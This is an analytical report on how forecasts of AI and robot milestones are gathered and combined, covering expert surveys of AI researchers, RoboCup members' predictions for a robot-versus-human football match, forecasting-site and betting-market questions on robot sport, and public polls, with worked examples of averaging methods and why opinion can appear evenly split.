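An example with two invented respondents shows the effect of averaging. Respondent A gives the answers above, which are a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 5 and 90% within 8. Respondent B gives the same probabilities for times four times as long, at 12, 20 and 32 years. A gamma curve with k = 7 and θ = 0.75 fits A's answers well, giving 11%, 50% and 91% at the three dates. A curve with k = 7 and θ = 3 fits B's equally well. The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach a given probability.

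| Curve | 25% | 50% | 75% | Years from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Respondent B | 15.2 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 10.4 |
| Average of the two | 5.0 | 9.3 | 20.0 | 15.0 |

The average curve is wider than either of the curves that went into it. It reaches 25% after five years, when A is at 50% and B is still close to zero. It doesn't reach 75% until year 20, when A has long been almost certain and B is only at 50%. The fifteen years between those dates mostly reflect how much A and B disagree. At 9.3 years, A's probability is 96% and B's is 4%, so someone who saw only the average might wrongly think that a typical expert is very unsure about the date.

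The same example shows why a few extra early or late forecasts could shift the median date by years, even if nobody's opinion changed much. Between years 8 and 12, the average curve climbs only from 46% to 55%, because A has almost finished rising and B has hardly started.

Grace and colleagues explain that the published 25–75% ranges show the uncertainty respondents expressed, combined across people, and are not margins of error. Surveying ten times as many researchers would pin down the average curve more precisely, but the ranges would stay about as wide. When the confidence band around a 2023 forecast is narrower than the one from 2022, it is because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

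Before fitting curves to the 2023 data, the organisers discarded roughly 1,350 of 17,793 answers, most of them because the respondent had left something out or had given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. When someone wrote "never" for a date, the organisers entered it as 100 million years, which keeps that person's curve low over any period of practical interest.

### Other ways to combine the same answers

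A researcher could also average the years at which people reach each probability, rather than the probabilities they give for each year. In the example, A reaches 50% after 5 years and B after 20, so the same two forecasts would give a combined median of 12.5 years instead of 9.3. The combined curve would be narrower, with about 6.5 years between the 25% and 75% points instead of 15.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the 2023 data to test ways of combining answers. Averaging the years people gave was useless in practice, because an answer of 100 million years outweighs all the others. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every job, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000.

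Another option is to take the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. Suppose a third respondent agrees exactly with B. The mean curve now reaches 50% after about 15 years, because A's early forecast still makes up a third of it. The median curve is the same as B's and reaches 50% after 20 years, so A's forecast has no effect on it. Whether the median is better depends on whether a lone dissenter is more likely to be well informed or badly mistaken, which the survey data can't show.

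Adamczewski compared mean and median forecasts for four occupations and for human-level AI in general. In every case, the median curve started lower than the mean curve and later overtook it, and it covered a narrower range of years. If the games follow the same pattern, using medians would make the earliest dates in the published ranges later and the latest dates earlier. He preferred the median partly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

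He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, their ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is a tenth as likely. With the geometric mean of the odds, the combined forecast falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But many of the fitted curves are almost at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve is enough to pull the combined forecast to 0% or 100%.

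The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and must match three answers, so it often misses one of them. In the worst cases, Adamczewski found, the fitting procedure matches two points exactly and ignores the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not happening by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Yet when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer, the combined forecasts hardly changed, apparently because the errors tend to cancel out across hundreds of people. The 2016 game dates rest on a few dozen people each, so there is less reason to expect the errors to cancel out there.

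### Naming the year or naming the probability

AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways. In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In a fixed-years question, they give the probability that it will be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one type of question for the whole survey.

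Respondents gave different forecasts depending on the form of the question, although someone with a settled curve in mind would give the same curve in either form. In 2023, the median date for human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities answers and 34 years away in the fixed-years answers. The organisers had assigned the two forms at random, so the difference comes from the form of the question and not from who answered it.

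The raw answers show the same doubling before curve fitting. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities questions expected human-level AI with 10% probability within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With fixed years, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The two groups differ most at the upper end. People will name a date by which they would be 90% sure, but they hesitate to give a high probability to a date chosen for them.

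In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that the form of a question affected the answers to all their questions about dates, including those about games. They knew of no good evidence about which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two with equal weight. This is reasonable, but it makes the published median for a game a compromise between two sets of answers that may differ substantially.

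The fixed-years questions have another weakness for games, because the earliest date they cover is ten years away. In 2016, five of the eight game medians were less than ten years away, and in 2023 all eight were ten years away or less. Respondents who received these questions could not say whether they expected a poker win in two years or in eight, so the gamma curve supplied that part of their forecast.

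The effect can be large. Suppose a respondent gives poker a 90% chance within 10 years, 99% within 20 and 100% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1 fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 3.0 years. Another respondent answers 90%, 100% and 100%. A curve with k = 7 fits almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 6.3 years. The two respondents differ by only one percentage point at 20 years, which may only reflect rounding, but the method places their median dates more than three years apart.

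The near-term dates for games are therefore less reliable than they look. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and named years directly, which limits the error in the combined dates. But the figures of 3.0 years for Angry Birds and 3.6 for poker are better read as "within a few years" than as forecasts of 2019 and 2020.

### Every task and every job

The largest effect of wording in these surveys was on forecasts about human work, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date, including those for games. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of about 70 years.

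That gap is hard to make sense of. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap also appeared in 2016, and it was even wider in 2022, when the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for jobs.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing between them. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and working through concrete cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the question was only about feasibility.

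The last two explanations could also affect forecasts for games. The question about the 5 km race mentions a robot body, so respondents could hardly have forgotten the physical side, but they may still have predicted when a lab will bother to build the machine rather than when a lab could build it. That would make their forecasts later, especially for games that few labs care about.

Adamczewski found that the forecast for tasks had been far more widely reported than the later one for occupations. Grace had raised the problem when she announced the 2022 results. In her text, which appears in Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), she gives 37 years as the headline figure for human-level AI but warns that it is biased because it leaves out the answers about occupations.

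Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions. The table shows when, by his calculations, the 2023 respondents' forecasts reach 20%, 50% and 80%. His figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
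| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows come from the same survey in the same month, so a journalist could accurately report that AI researchers expect full automation by 2047, by 2073 or by 2110. For most of the games, the possible error is surely fewer years, since the forecast dates are much closer. But if forecasts for nearly the same achievement, described in two ways, can be 70 years apart, then a gap of two or three years between StarCraft and the full set of Atari games is not strong evidence that researchers think one is harder than the other.

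### How far the researchers thought they disagreed

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

Their forecasts suggest that they underestimated the disagreement. Among people asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. The other 30% of respondents fell outside that range, but only 10% thought that they disagreed a lot. Some of those who said "not much" were right, because some people in any group are close to the middle. Others probably had no clear idea what their colleagues believed, since researchers often argue about methods and results but have few occasions to compare forecasts.

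The question didn't cover games, and researchers may know each other's views on StarCraft better than on human-level AI. Still, opinions about nearer milestones also varied widely. The job of shop assistant is a useful comparison, because its median date in 2023 came shortly after those of the 5 km race and Go. According to Adamczewski, a quarter of respondents put the chance that machines could do that job by 2043 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 90% or more. The middle 70% of answers ran from 10% to 98%.

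## What roboticists, forecasting sites and the public expect of robots at sport

The AI Impacts surveys include only one physical game, the 5 km race. Forecasts about football, tennis and table tennis come from much smaller groups: 39 members of the RoboCup community, a few dozen users of forecasting sites, and executives at companies that build humanoid robots.

Roboticists and forecasters seem to disagree about football. Most of the RoboCup members expected the human champions to win a match against robots in 2050, usually by several goals. A handful of people on forecasting sites put the chance that robots will have beaten professional players by then at slightly more than half. Part of the gap arises because the questions name different opponents and call for different kinds of answer. Pollsters have asked the public whether they would watch robots play sport, but there seems to be no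 good poll on when people expect robots to win.

### The poll of RoboCup members

Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to RoboCup's general mailing list and to the lists of its leagues. The 39 people who replied had been involved in RoboCup for nine and a half years on average. Seventeen were students, twelve were professors, and most of the other ten were researchers or worked in industry. Sixteen had experience in the Humanoid League, and twelve in the simulation leagues, where the players exist only in software.

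The questionnaire asked when the first full game between humanoid robots and humans would take place. Answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, with a median of 2040. One person wrote 9999, which the researchers took to mean "never". Two gave dates that had already passed, perhaps because they were thinking of the informal matches that RoboCup's trustees play against robots every year.

The members also predicted the score of a match in 2050.

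| Expected result in 2050 | Respondents | Mean margin in goals | Median margin in goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans win | 27 | 12.89 | 5 |
| Draw | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots win | 8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Fourteen people thought the robots would not score, and two thought the humans would not. The mean margin for a human win is much higher than the median because some members predicted very large margins. If all 27 gave a margin, the 13 largest must have averaged more than 21 goals. Even losing by the median of five goals would be a heavy defeat at a World Cup, so most of those who backed the humans did not expect a close match.

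The members therefore expected a first full match in about 2040 and a comfortable human victory ten years later. The poll had no question about when robots would win, so it has no median date for that. A member who predicted a 5–0 human win in 2050 might have expected robots to win in 2060, in 2150 or never.

With only 39 respondents, the percentages are imprecise. If the respondents were a random sample, probably between 54% and 81% of the whole community would expect a human win, and between 11% and 36% a robot win. The majority expecting a human win is therefore unlikely to be due to the small sample alone.

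A bigger worry is that respondents chose whether to take part, which could bias the results in either direction. People who believe in the 2050 goal may be keener to answer questions about it, while a questionnaire about the field's main challenges may attract people who spend their days on unsolved problems. The researchers don't say how many people received the link. They also don't compare answers from different leagues, so readers can't tell whether those who build humanoids were more pessimistic than those who work in simulation.

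The answers may also be older than the paper, which came out in 2023 but describes 2040 as "only two decades" after the survey. This suggests that the members replied closer to 2020, and humanoid robots have improved a lot since then.

### What the members thought was hardest

The questionnaire asked members to rank twelve research areas by how important they are for the 2050 match and by how difficult it will be to reach the level the match requires. Locomotion came first in both rankings. The next most difficult were robustness, decision-making, awareness of the surroundings, and safety. Computer vision came eleventh for difficulty, ahead of only the material of the robot's surface.

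Before showing members the list, the researchers asked them to describe the biggest obstacles to the 2050 goal in their own words. Locomotion again came up most often, in nine answers, and energy came up in seven. In the later ranking, energy came only seventh for difficulty and tenth for importance. The two results don't conflict, because a member can consider batteries a serious obstacle and still rank six other problems above them, but they do show that the ranking depends on how the researchers asked.

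Locomotion has since improved quickly. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that new humanoids at RoboCup fall less often and no longer need a person walking behind them. He credited better hardware and new training methods, in which a robot learns to walk in simulation before walking on a real pitch. Many teams no longer build their own robots. According to The Next Web, 38 of the 59 teams in the humanoid leagues in 2026 used machines from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics, which handles running, sudden stops and getting up after a fall. Most of the leading teams now concentrate on software.

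If the researchers repeated the poll today, decision-making might rank higher. Locomotion could still rank first, because the poll asked about the level needed in 2050, and keeping up with a professional winger for ninety minutes is much harder than staying upright on a small pitch.

Roboticists who spoke about football in 2026 were mostly encouraged by the progress but rarely gave dates of their own. Biswas said that the trustees' annual match against the robots "used to be trivial" and is now "getting less easy". He also said in the same conversation that functioning humanoid robots do not yet exist. Ubbo Visser, the president of the RoboCup Federation, said that better hardware and AI had put the sport "on another level" (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*).

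Roboticists who name a year usually name 2050. Cursor's *Tech United ends in Humanoid Robot Games prelims* reports that Tech United, a team from Eindhoven University of Technology, hopes to beat professional footballers with humanoids by around 2050. A competitor at RoboCup 2026 called beating the FIFA champions in 2050 the team's "ultimate goal". These statements repeat RoboCup's goal, so they are poor evidence of when the speakers think it will happen.

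### Football on Metaculus

Forecasting sites collect dates and probabilities. Since November 2023, Metaculus users have been able to forecast when robots will beat professional human players, in *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer)* (2023). A related question is whether RoboCup will announce such a win before 2050. A narrower one, *Will an anthropomorphic robot … win in a football (soccer) penalty shootout*, by the users konon454 and ekaterina8vikhrova, is whether a humanoid will beat a professional on penalties before 2035.

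| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots beat professionals at football | October 2024 | Median August 2048, quartiles 2039 and 2063 | 9 |
| Robots beat professionals at football | May 2025 | Median December 2044, quartiles 2036 and 2058 | 9 |
| RoboCup announces such a win before 2050 | May 2025 | 55% | – |
| Humanoid wins a penalty shootout before 2035 | September 2024 | 57% | 26 |
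| Humanoid wins a penalty shootout before 2035 | October 2024 | 75% | 29 |
| Humanoid wins a penalty shootout before 2035 | September 2026 | 55% | 39 |

The forecasts for a full match and for an announcement by RoboCup are close. If the probability rises evenly between the median and the upper quartile, the October 2024 forecast implies about a 52% chance that robots will beat professionals before 2050, and the May 2025 forecast implies about 59%. Forecasters on the RoboCup question gave 55%. In May 2025, Metaculus also showed a 2.7% chance that robots would not win until after 2150, if at all.

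The 55% forecast is for an easier task than the one in the poll, where only 8 of 39 RoboCup members expected the robots to win. The members predicted a match against the human world champions, whereas the Metaculus questions require only professional opponents, and a team from a lower professional league would apparently count. The Metaculus questions also require only one win at any time before 2050, while the poll concerned a single match. Football has few goals and many upsets, so a weaker team that keeps playing will win eventually.

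The members named only the result they expected, while the forecasters gave probabilities, so comparing 21% of members with the forecasters' 55% probability exaggerates the difference between the groups. The members may still have been more pessimistic, as their predicted scores suggest.

The median moved almost four years earlier between October 2024 and May 2025. Nine forecasters are too few for this to mean much, since two or three people revising their dates could have caused it. The shift is also small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters expressed, as the quartiles are more than twenty years apart in both forecasts.

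The penalty question has attracted more forecasters, but its forecast has been even less stable. It rose from 57% to 75% within about a month as the number of forecasters went from 26 to 29. When the forecast was 75%, Metaculus showed a range of 30% to 83%, so some forecasters thought a win unlikely and others thought it very likely. By September 2026 the forecast had fallen to 55%, and it had moved seven points in the previous week.

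A forecast with a deadline should fall as time runs out, so the drop from 75% to 55% doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about robots. If someone gave a 75% chance in October 2024 and thought a win equally likely in every year that began without one, their forecast would fall to about 68% after two years without a win, even if they hadn't changed their mind. Starting from the September figure of 57%, it would fall to about 49%. The 55% forecast is therefore lower than the October figure would imply and slightly higher than the September figure would. It isn't clear which way opinion moved, although the winning time in the humanoid 100 m fell from over 20 seconds to under nine over those two years.

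A shootout removes passing, tackling and most of the running, so it makes sense to expect a robot to win on penalties sooner than in a full match. The question's title doesn't specify whether the robot must also keep goal, or whether the professional must be a goalkeeper. A robot that only has to shoot may not need much skill if it can kick hard enough. The Next Web mentions a viral video in which a Booster robot's penalty went through a wall.

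Unlike the AI Impacts milestones, all these questions require someone to stage the contest. A robot that could beat a professional at penalties in 2034 would not count unless a professional agreed to face it.

### Bets on table tennis, tennis and the marathon

On Manifold, users write their own questions and bet play money on the answers, and the market price serves as a probability. Its questions cover more sports but have even fewer participants.

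In May 2026, Manifold's *Will an autonomous robot beat an Olympic champion at table tennis*, which had 12 traders, put the chance of this happening before 2028 at 24%. The robot must win a standard match without remote control against an active player who has won Olympic gold. It does not need to be humanoid.

The traders may not have known how good the best robot had become. On 10 June, Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) announced that its table tennis robot, Ace, had beaten seven ranked professionals under official rules between February and April. One of them was Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26. A year earlier, Ace could beat elite players but not professionals, and it won its first game against a professional only in December 2025. Given these results, 24% looks low as the probability that a robot will be good enough by the end of 2027. It may be closer to the probability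 that an Olympic champion will agree to play a match and lose it.

Some of these forecasts tell us little, as one on tennis shows. In May 2026, Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot beat a human tennis pro* gave a humanoid a 50% chance of beating a top-100 player in a full singles match before 2029, the same chance before 2035, and a 66% chance for 2040. Taken literally, these figures leave no chance of a first win from 2029 through 2034. Only one person had traded on the question, presumably without considering every date.

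The marathon question is a better example of how the wording can decide a bet. In May 2025, the 27 traders on Manifold's *Humanoid robot breaks human marathon record before 2027?* put the chance at 53%. Two months later, with one more trader, the probability was 25%. The robot has to complete the full 42.195 km in less than 2 hours and 35 seconds. At the pace of its winning half-marathon in April 2026, Lightning would take about 1 hour 41 minutes, nearly twenty minutes inside that limit, but a half-marathon does not count. A trader who correctly predicted the speed of humanoids in 2026 could therefore lose because no company entered a robot in a full marathon, or because the robot's batteries lasted only half the distance.

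### Robot makers and the 100 metres

The most precise forecasts by people in robotics were about sprinting, and they came from companies that make humanoids. In October 2025 Wang Chuang, an executive at the Chinese start-up AgiBot, predicted that at the next World Humanoid Robot Games "we will see robots run faster than Bolt". The humanoid record at the time was 21.50 seconds (Peng, 2025, *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*), so robots would have to more than halve their time in ten months. Wang reasoned that a robot can improve rapidly when its makers optimise it for a single task such as running.

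He was right. Tiangong Ultra, the robot that had set the record of 21.50 seconds, won the 2026 final in 8.64. His forecast was easy to check because it named the event, the year and the time to beat, but it did not cover whether people would steer the robots. Peng reports that at the 2025 games, people with remote controllers steered the robots forward, back, left or right, while software controlled their body movements. By 2026, more than 40% of events required full autonomy, according to Huawei, a partner of the games quoted by SBS.

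A forecast by Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, is harder to judge. According to China Daily, he said at a business forum on 17 March 2026 that humanoids might run faster than humans "by around mid-year" and that their 100 m times "could drop below 10 seconds". TechNode (2026) presented this as a prediction that they would beat Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. A time of 9.8 seconds would have met the first threshold but not the second. The robots eventually beat both times, but at games held in late August, somewhat after mid-year.

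Much earlier, The Standard's *Unitree H1 sets 10ms global speed record* had said that a test video of a Unitree robot reaching 10 metres per second "vindicates" Wang's prediction. But a robot with that top speed can't run 100 m in under ten seconds. It would take exactly ten even if it started at full speed, and it has to accelerate first. According to China Daily, a humanoid from Zhejiang University and a Shanghai company had also reached 10 metres per second in February, a month before Wang made his forecast.

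Both executives had a commercial interest in their forecasts. In March, the month of Wang Xingxing's forecast, the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application to go public, and bold predictions are good publicity for a company seeking to do so. But people who run robot companies also see test results before anyone else, and they can help make their own forecasts come true by building a faster robot. These advantages help them predict the next few months better than an outside forecaster could, but help little with 2050.

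Wang Xingxing was more cautious about what robots can do in general. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from their "ChatGPT moment"* that he expressed this view in the week that Unitree's shares rose 460% after its flotation. Promising useful household robots soon would have suited the company better, so his caution is more persuasive than the sprint forecast. The two views are consistent, because a sprint is a single task for which engineers can optimise a robot, while football requires many skills at once.

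### What the public expects

Polls about robots and sport have mostly measured the public's interest. In a July 2025 YouGov survey of more than 1,000 sports fans in the United States, 40% were at least a little interested in watching human athletes compete against robots, as were 57% of those aged 18 to 34. An all-robot league appealed to about a third of the fans.

The survey also found that 17% of respondents thought robot leagues could eventually become as popular as human sports, though only 6% of those aged 55 and over did. These answers are forecasts of popularity, not skill. Computers have played chess better than people for decades, yet the public still prefers to watch human champions. Similarly, a fan could expect robots to be unbeatable at football by 2040 but also expect that nobody would pay to watch them.

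The closest thing to a public forecast for robots at sport comes from a survey about work. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Americans expect robots to start taking people's jobs within five years. A robot could do that by moving boxes in a warehouse, which requires much less agility than playing football. The survey does suggest that people don't think capable robots are far off, at least in other people's jobs.

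A direct comparison between the public and experts requires forecasts about AI in general, and these point in opposite directions.

| Event | When the public answered | Public's median date | Experts' median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, US public | 2018 | 2026 | 2061 |
| Human-level AI, readers of a news article | 2017 | 2039 | 2061 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2026 | 2037 | 2030 |

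*High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The median respondent put the chance of human-level AI at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When the researchers combined the answers in the same way as AI Impacts, they got a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years earlier than in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

The 2026 date has the same weakness as the near-term dates for games, because respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The probability they gave for 2028 is more reliable, and it still puts the public's forecast decades earlier than the researchers'. The question format probably doesn't explain this gap, because asking for probabilities by fixed years tends to produce later dates, at least among AI researchers.

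The difference in definitions may explain more of the gap. The public estimated when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The AI researchers had a harder standard, under which machines must outdo all humans at all tasks. GovAI doubts that this matters much, partly because the gap is so large and partly because a pilot survey with another definition gave similar results. But the pilot described systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also easier to reach, so it doesn't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

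The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were less optimistic about 2068 than the whole sample, giving a median of 73% against 88%. For 2028 they were almost as optimistic as everyone else, at 50%. The news readers in the table come from Toby Walsh's survey, in which the AI experts and the roboticists both gave dates more than twenty years later than the readers did.

By 2026, the order had reversed on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year in which participants forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented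 the panel's first surveys, also reported that experts predict "much faster AI progress than the general public".

The groups agreed much more closely about the near future. When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The public expected this to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5, so all three groups expected the length to double in about eight months. It would then have to grow less than threefold to reach eight hours. If each group's medians were a single forecaster's predictions, the public would be expecting each further doubling to take about seven years, the experts two to three, and the superforecasters about one.

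So the public gave a later date because it expected progress to slow sharply, not because it had a low opinion of what AI could already do. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the organisation behind the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already longer than the public expected by December.

The surveys can't establish whether the public used to overestimate AI and now underestimates it, because the questions changed too. People may find it easy to imagine a machine as clever as an average person, which they have often seen in films, but hard to form any view about a software benchmark. Experts' forecasts have also changed. The AI Impacts date for human-level AI went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which was still well after the public's date from 2018. Both groups would have to be asked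 the same question in different years to show how much of the change was in their opinions.

The public could therefore expect robots to surpass humans at sport earlier or later than roboticists do. Someone who has just watched a humanoid beat Bolt's record may expect robots to beat humans at football within a few years, while a fan who has watched the same robot crash into a padded wall may expect that to take another century.

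## How a near-even split of opinion arises

A newspaper could write "experts are split" to describe the 55% chance of a robot football victory before 2050, or to describe a poll in which half the respondents answered yes and every respondent was almost certain of their answer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) says that its experts "disagreed on almost everything", which could also describe several patterns of opinion.

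Three hypothetical groups of 20 forecasters illustrate the difference. Each forecaster gives a probability that robots will beat the human football champions by 2050. In a yes-or-no poll, those who gave more than 50% would answer yes and those who gave less would answer no.

| Group | Individual probabilities | Yes-or-no result | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten at 70%, ten at 10% | 10 yes, 10 no | 40% |
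| B | All twenty at 52% | 20 yes, 0 no | 52% |
| C | Five at 95%, fifteen at 35% | 5 yes, 15 no | 50% |

Group A's vote splits evenly, but its average is 40% and none of its members is close to 50%. Group B's vote is unanimous, even though all its members are close to 50%. Group C averages exactly 50%, although three quarters of its members would answer no. A group whose members all answer about 50% must also average about 50%. Otherwise, an even vote, an average of about 50% and individual answers of about 50% do not imply one another.

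Only group A's result is a near-even split as defined here. A split like this can have several causes, some of which have little to do with disagreement about robots.

### A deadline near the median

Suppose that each member of a large group has a personal median date for a robot victory, and that these dates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its centre is 2048, the median that Metaculus showed in October 2024 for a win over professionals, and its standard deviation is 15 years. A member answers yes if his or her own median date falls before the deadline d, so the share answering yes is

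Φ((d − 2048) / 15),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. The table gives the result for three deadlines, and also for groups whose dates are closer together or further apart.

| Deadline | Yes, if the standard deviation is 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| 2050 | 66% | 55% | 53% |
| 2060 | 99% | 79% | 66% |

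If forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 years, the group looks sceptical about 2040, divided about 2050 and confident about 2060, even though nobody has changed their mind between the questions. Between 40% and 60% of the group would answer yes for any deadline from about 2044 to 2052.

A deadline of 2048 would split all three groups exactly in half. A near-even split at one deadline therefore doesn't show whether people's forecasts differ by a few years or by half a century.

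A forecast for AI in general shows how much a deadline can matter. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as affordable AI that outdoes even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

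An expert who held exactly these views would give a chance of 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039, then 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. They would answer no if asked whether it will happen by 2050, and yes if asked about 2065. The probability would pass 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050, because the published median date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

### Why so many questions are close calls

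People who write forecasting questions tend to choose ones with uncertain answers. Few would ask whether a computer will beat the world chess champion next year, or whether robots will win the next World Cup.

There is a good reason for this preference. The information that a forecaster who gives an event a probability p expects to gain from learning the result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

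The expected information from learning the result of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.29 bits at 95% and only 0.08 bits at 99%. A site that wants to learn as much as possible from each result should therefore prefer questions close to 50%. A researcher who co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report defended a disputed question partly for a similar reason, saying the middle range of probabilities was interesting and underexplored.

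Forecasting questions are a poor sample of possible futures. If half the robot questions on a site have forecasts between 40% and 60%, that may be because the question writers chose deadlines that left the outcome uncertain, rather than because robotics is that unpredictable. Journalists then favor the questions with close forecasts, since these make better stories than questions on which everyone agrees.

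RoboCup's 2050 goal is different because its founders chose the date by analogy, long before these forecasts were made, so if forecasters are now divided about it, that is partly a coincidence.

### Yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no poll counts a forecaster who gives a 48% chance as a no and one who gives a 52% chance as a yes. Ten forecasters at 48% and ten at 52% would therefore produce a tie, but so would ten at 2% and ten at 98%. The average forecast is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't show how far apart the forecasters are either.

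Odds give a better idea of how far apart two forecasters are. A probability of 48% corresponds to odds of 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, and 52% to odds of about 1.08. Moving from the first to the second takes evidence only 1.17 times as likely if robots will win as if they won't, which one encouraging tournament might provide. Moving from 2% to 98% takes evidence 2,401 times as likely if robots will win as if they won't.

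When every member of a group is near 50%, a small shift in their estimates can also change the vote dramatically. If everyone in the 48–52 group became three percentage points more optimistic, the average would rise only from 50% to 53%, but the vote would go from 10–10 to 20–0. A newspaper comparing the two polls might report a large change of opinion.

### Small samples

Chance alone can produce a near-even split. If 70% of a large community would answer yes, a random sample of nine people would still split 5–4 one way or the other about a quarter of the time.

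The usual remedy is to give a 95% interval, which contains the true shares that fit the sample reasonably well. If a sample of n people gives a share s, the interval consists of every true share p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the 8 of 39 RoboCup members who expected a robot win, this gives an interval of about 11% to 36%. If 20 of the 39 had expected one, the interval would have been 36% to 66%. A lopsided result in a poll of that size can rule out an even split, but a result near 50% can't establish one, because it would also fit a clear majority in either direction.

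The calculation assumes that the respondents are a random sample. A larger sample narrows the interval but does not fix a badly chosen deadline or an ambiguous question.

### "Fifty-fifty" as "don't know"

Some people who answer 50% don't mean it as a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found suspiciously many 50s in surveys about relatively unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, this "blip" appeared when people could write any percentage and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that the open-ended format led some people to write 50 to mean they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, then studied what makes the blip larger or smaller.

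When people answer 50% because they have no idea, they pull the average towards 50%. Suppose 60 informed respondents give an event a 10% chance and 40 others answer 50% for this reason. The average is 26%, more than twice the informed estimate. If the informed respondents already average about 50%, the other answers hardly change the result, so readers can't detect them from the average.

A coin toss shows why the two meanings are easy to confuse. In Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don’t Know*, the writer asks people for the probability of heads before tossing a coin, after tossing it, and after looking at it without showing them. People tend to say "50–50" each time, but the answer describes chance only before the toss. Once the result is fixed, it describes what the person doesn't know.

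50% is a good answer for a coin toss because people know that heads and tails are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing about robots has no similar reason to choose 50% for a football match in 2050. Asking about other dates may show whether an answer of 50% is a real estimate or a sign that the person doesn't know. Taken literally, answering 50% for 2040, 2050 and 2060 rules out a first robot victory between 2040 and 2060, which few people would believe if they thought about it.

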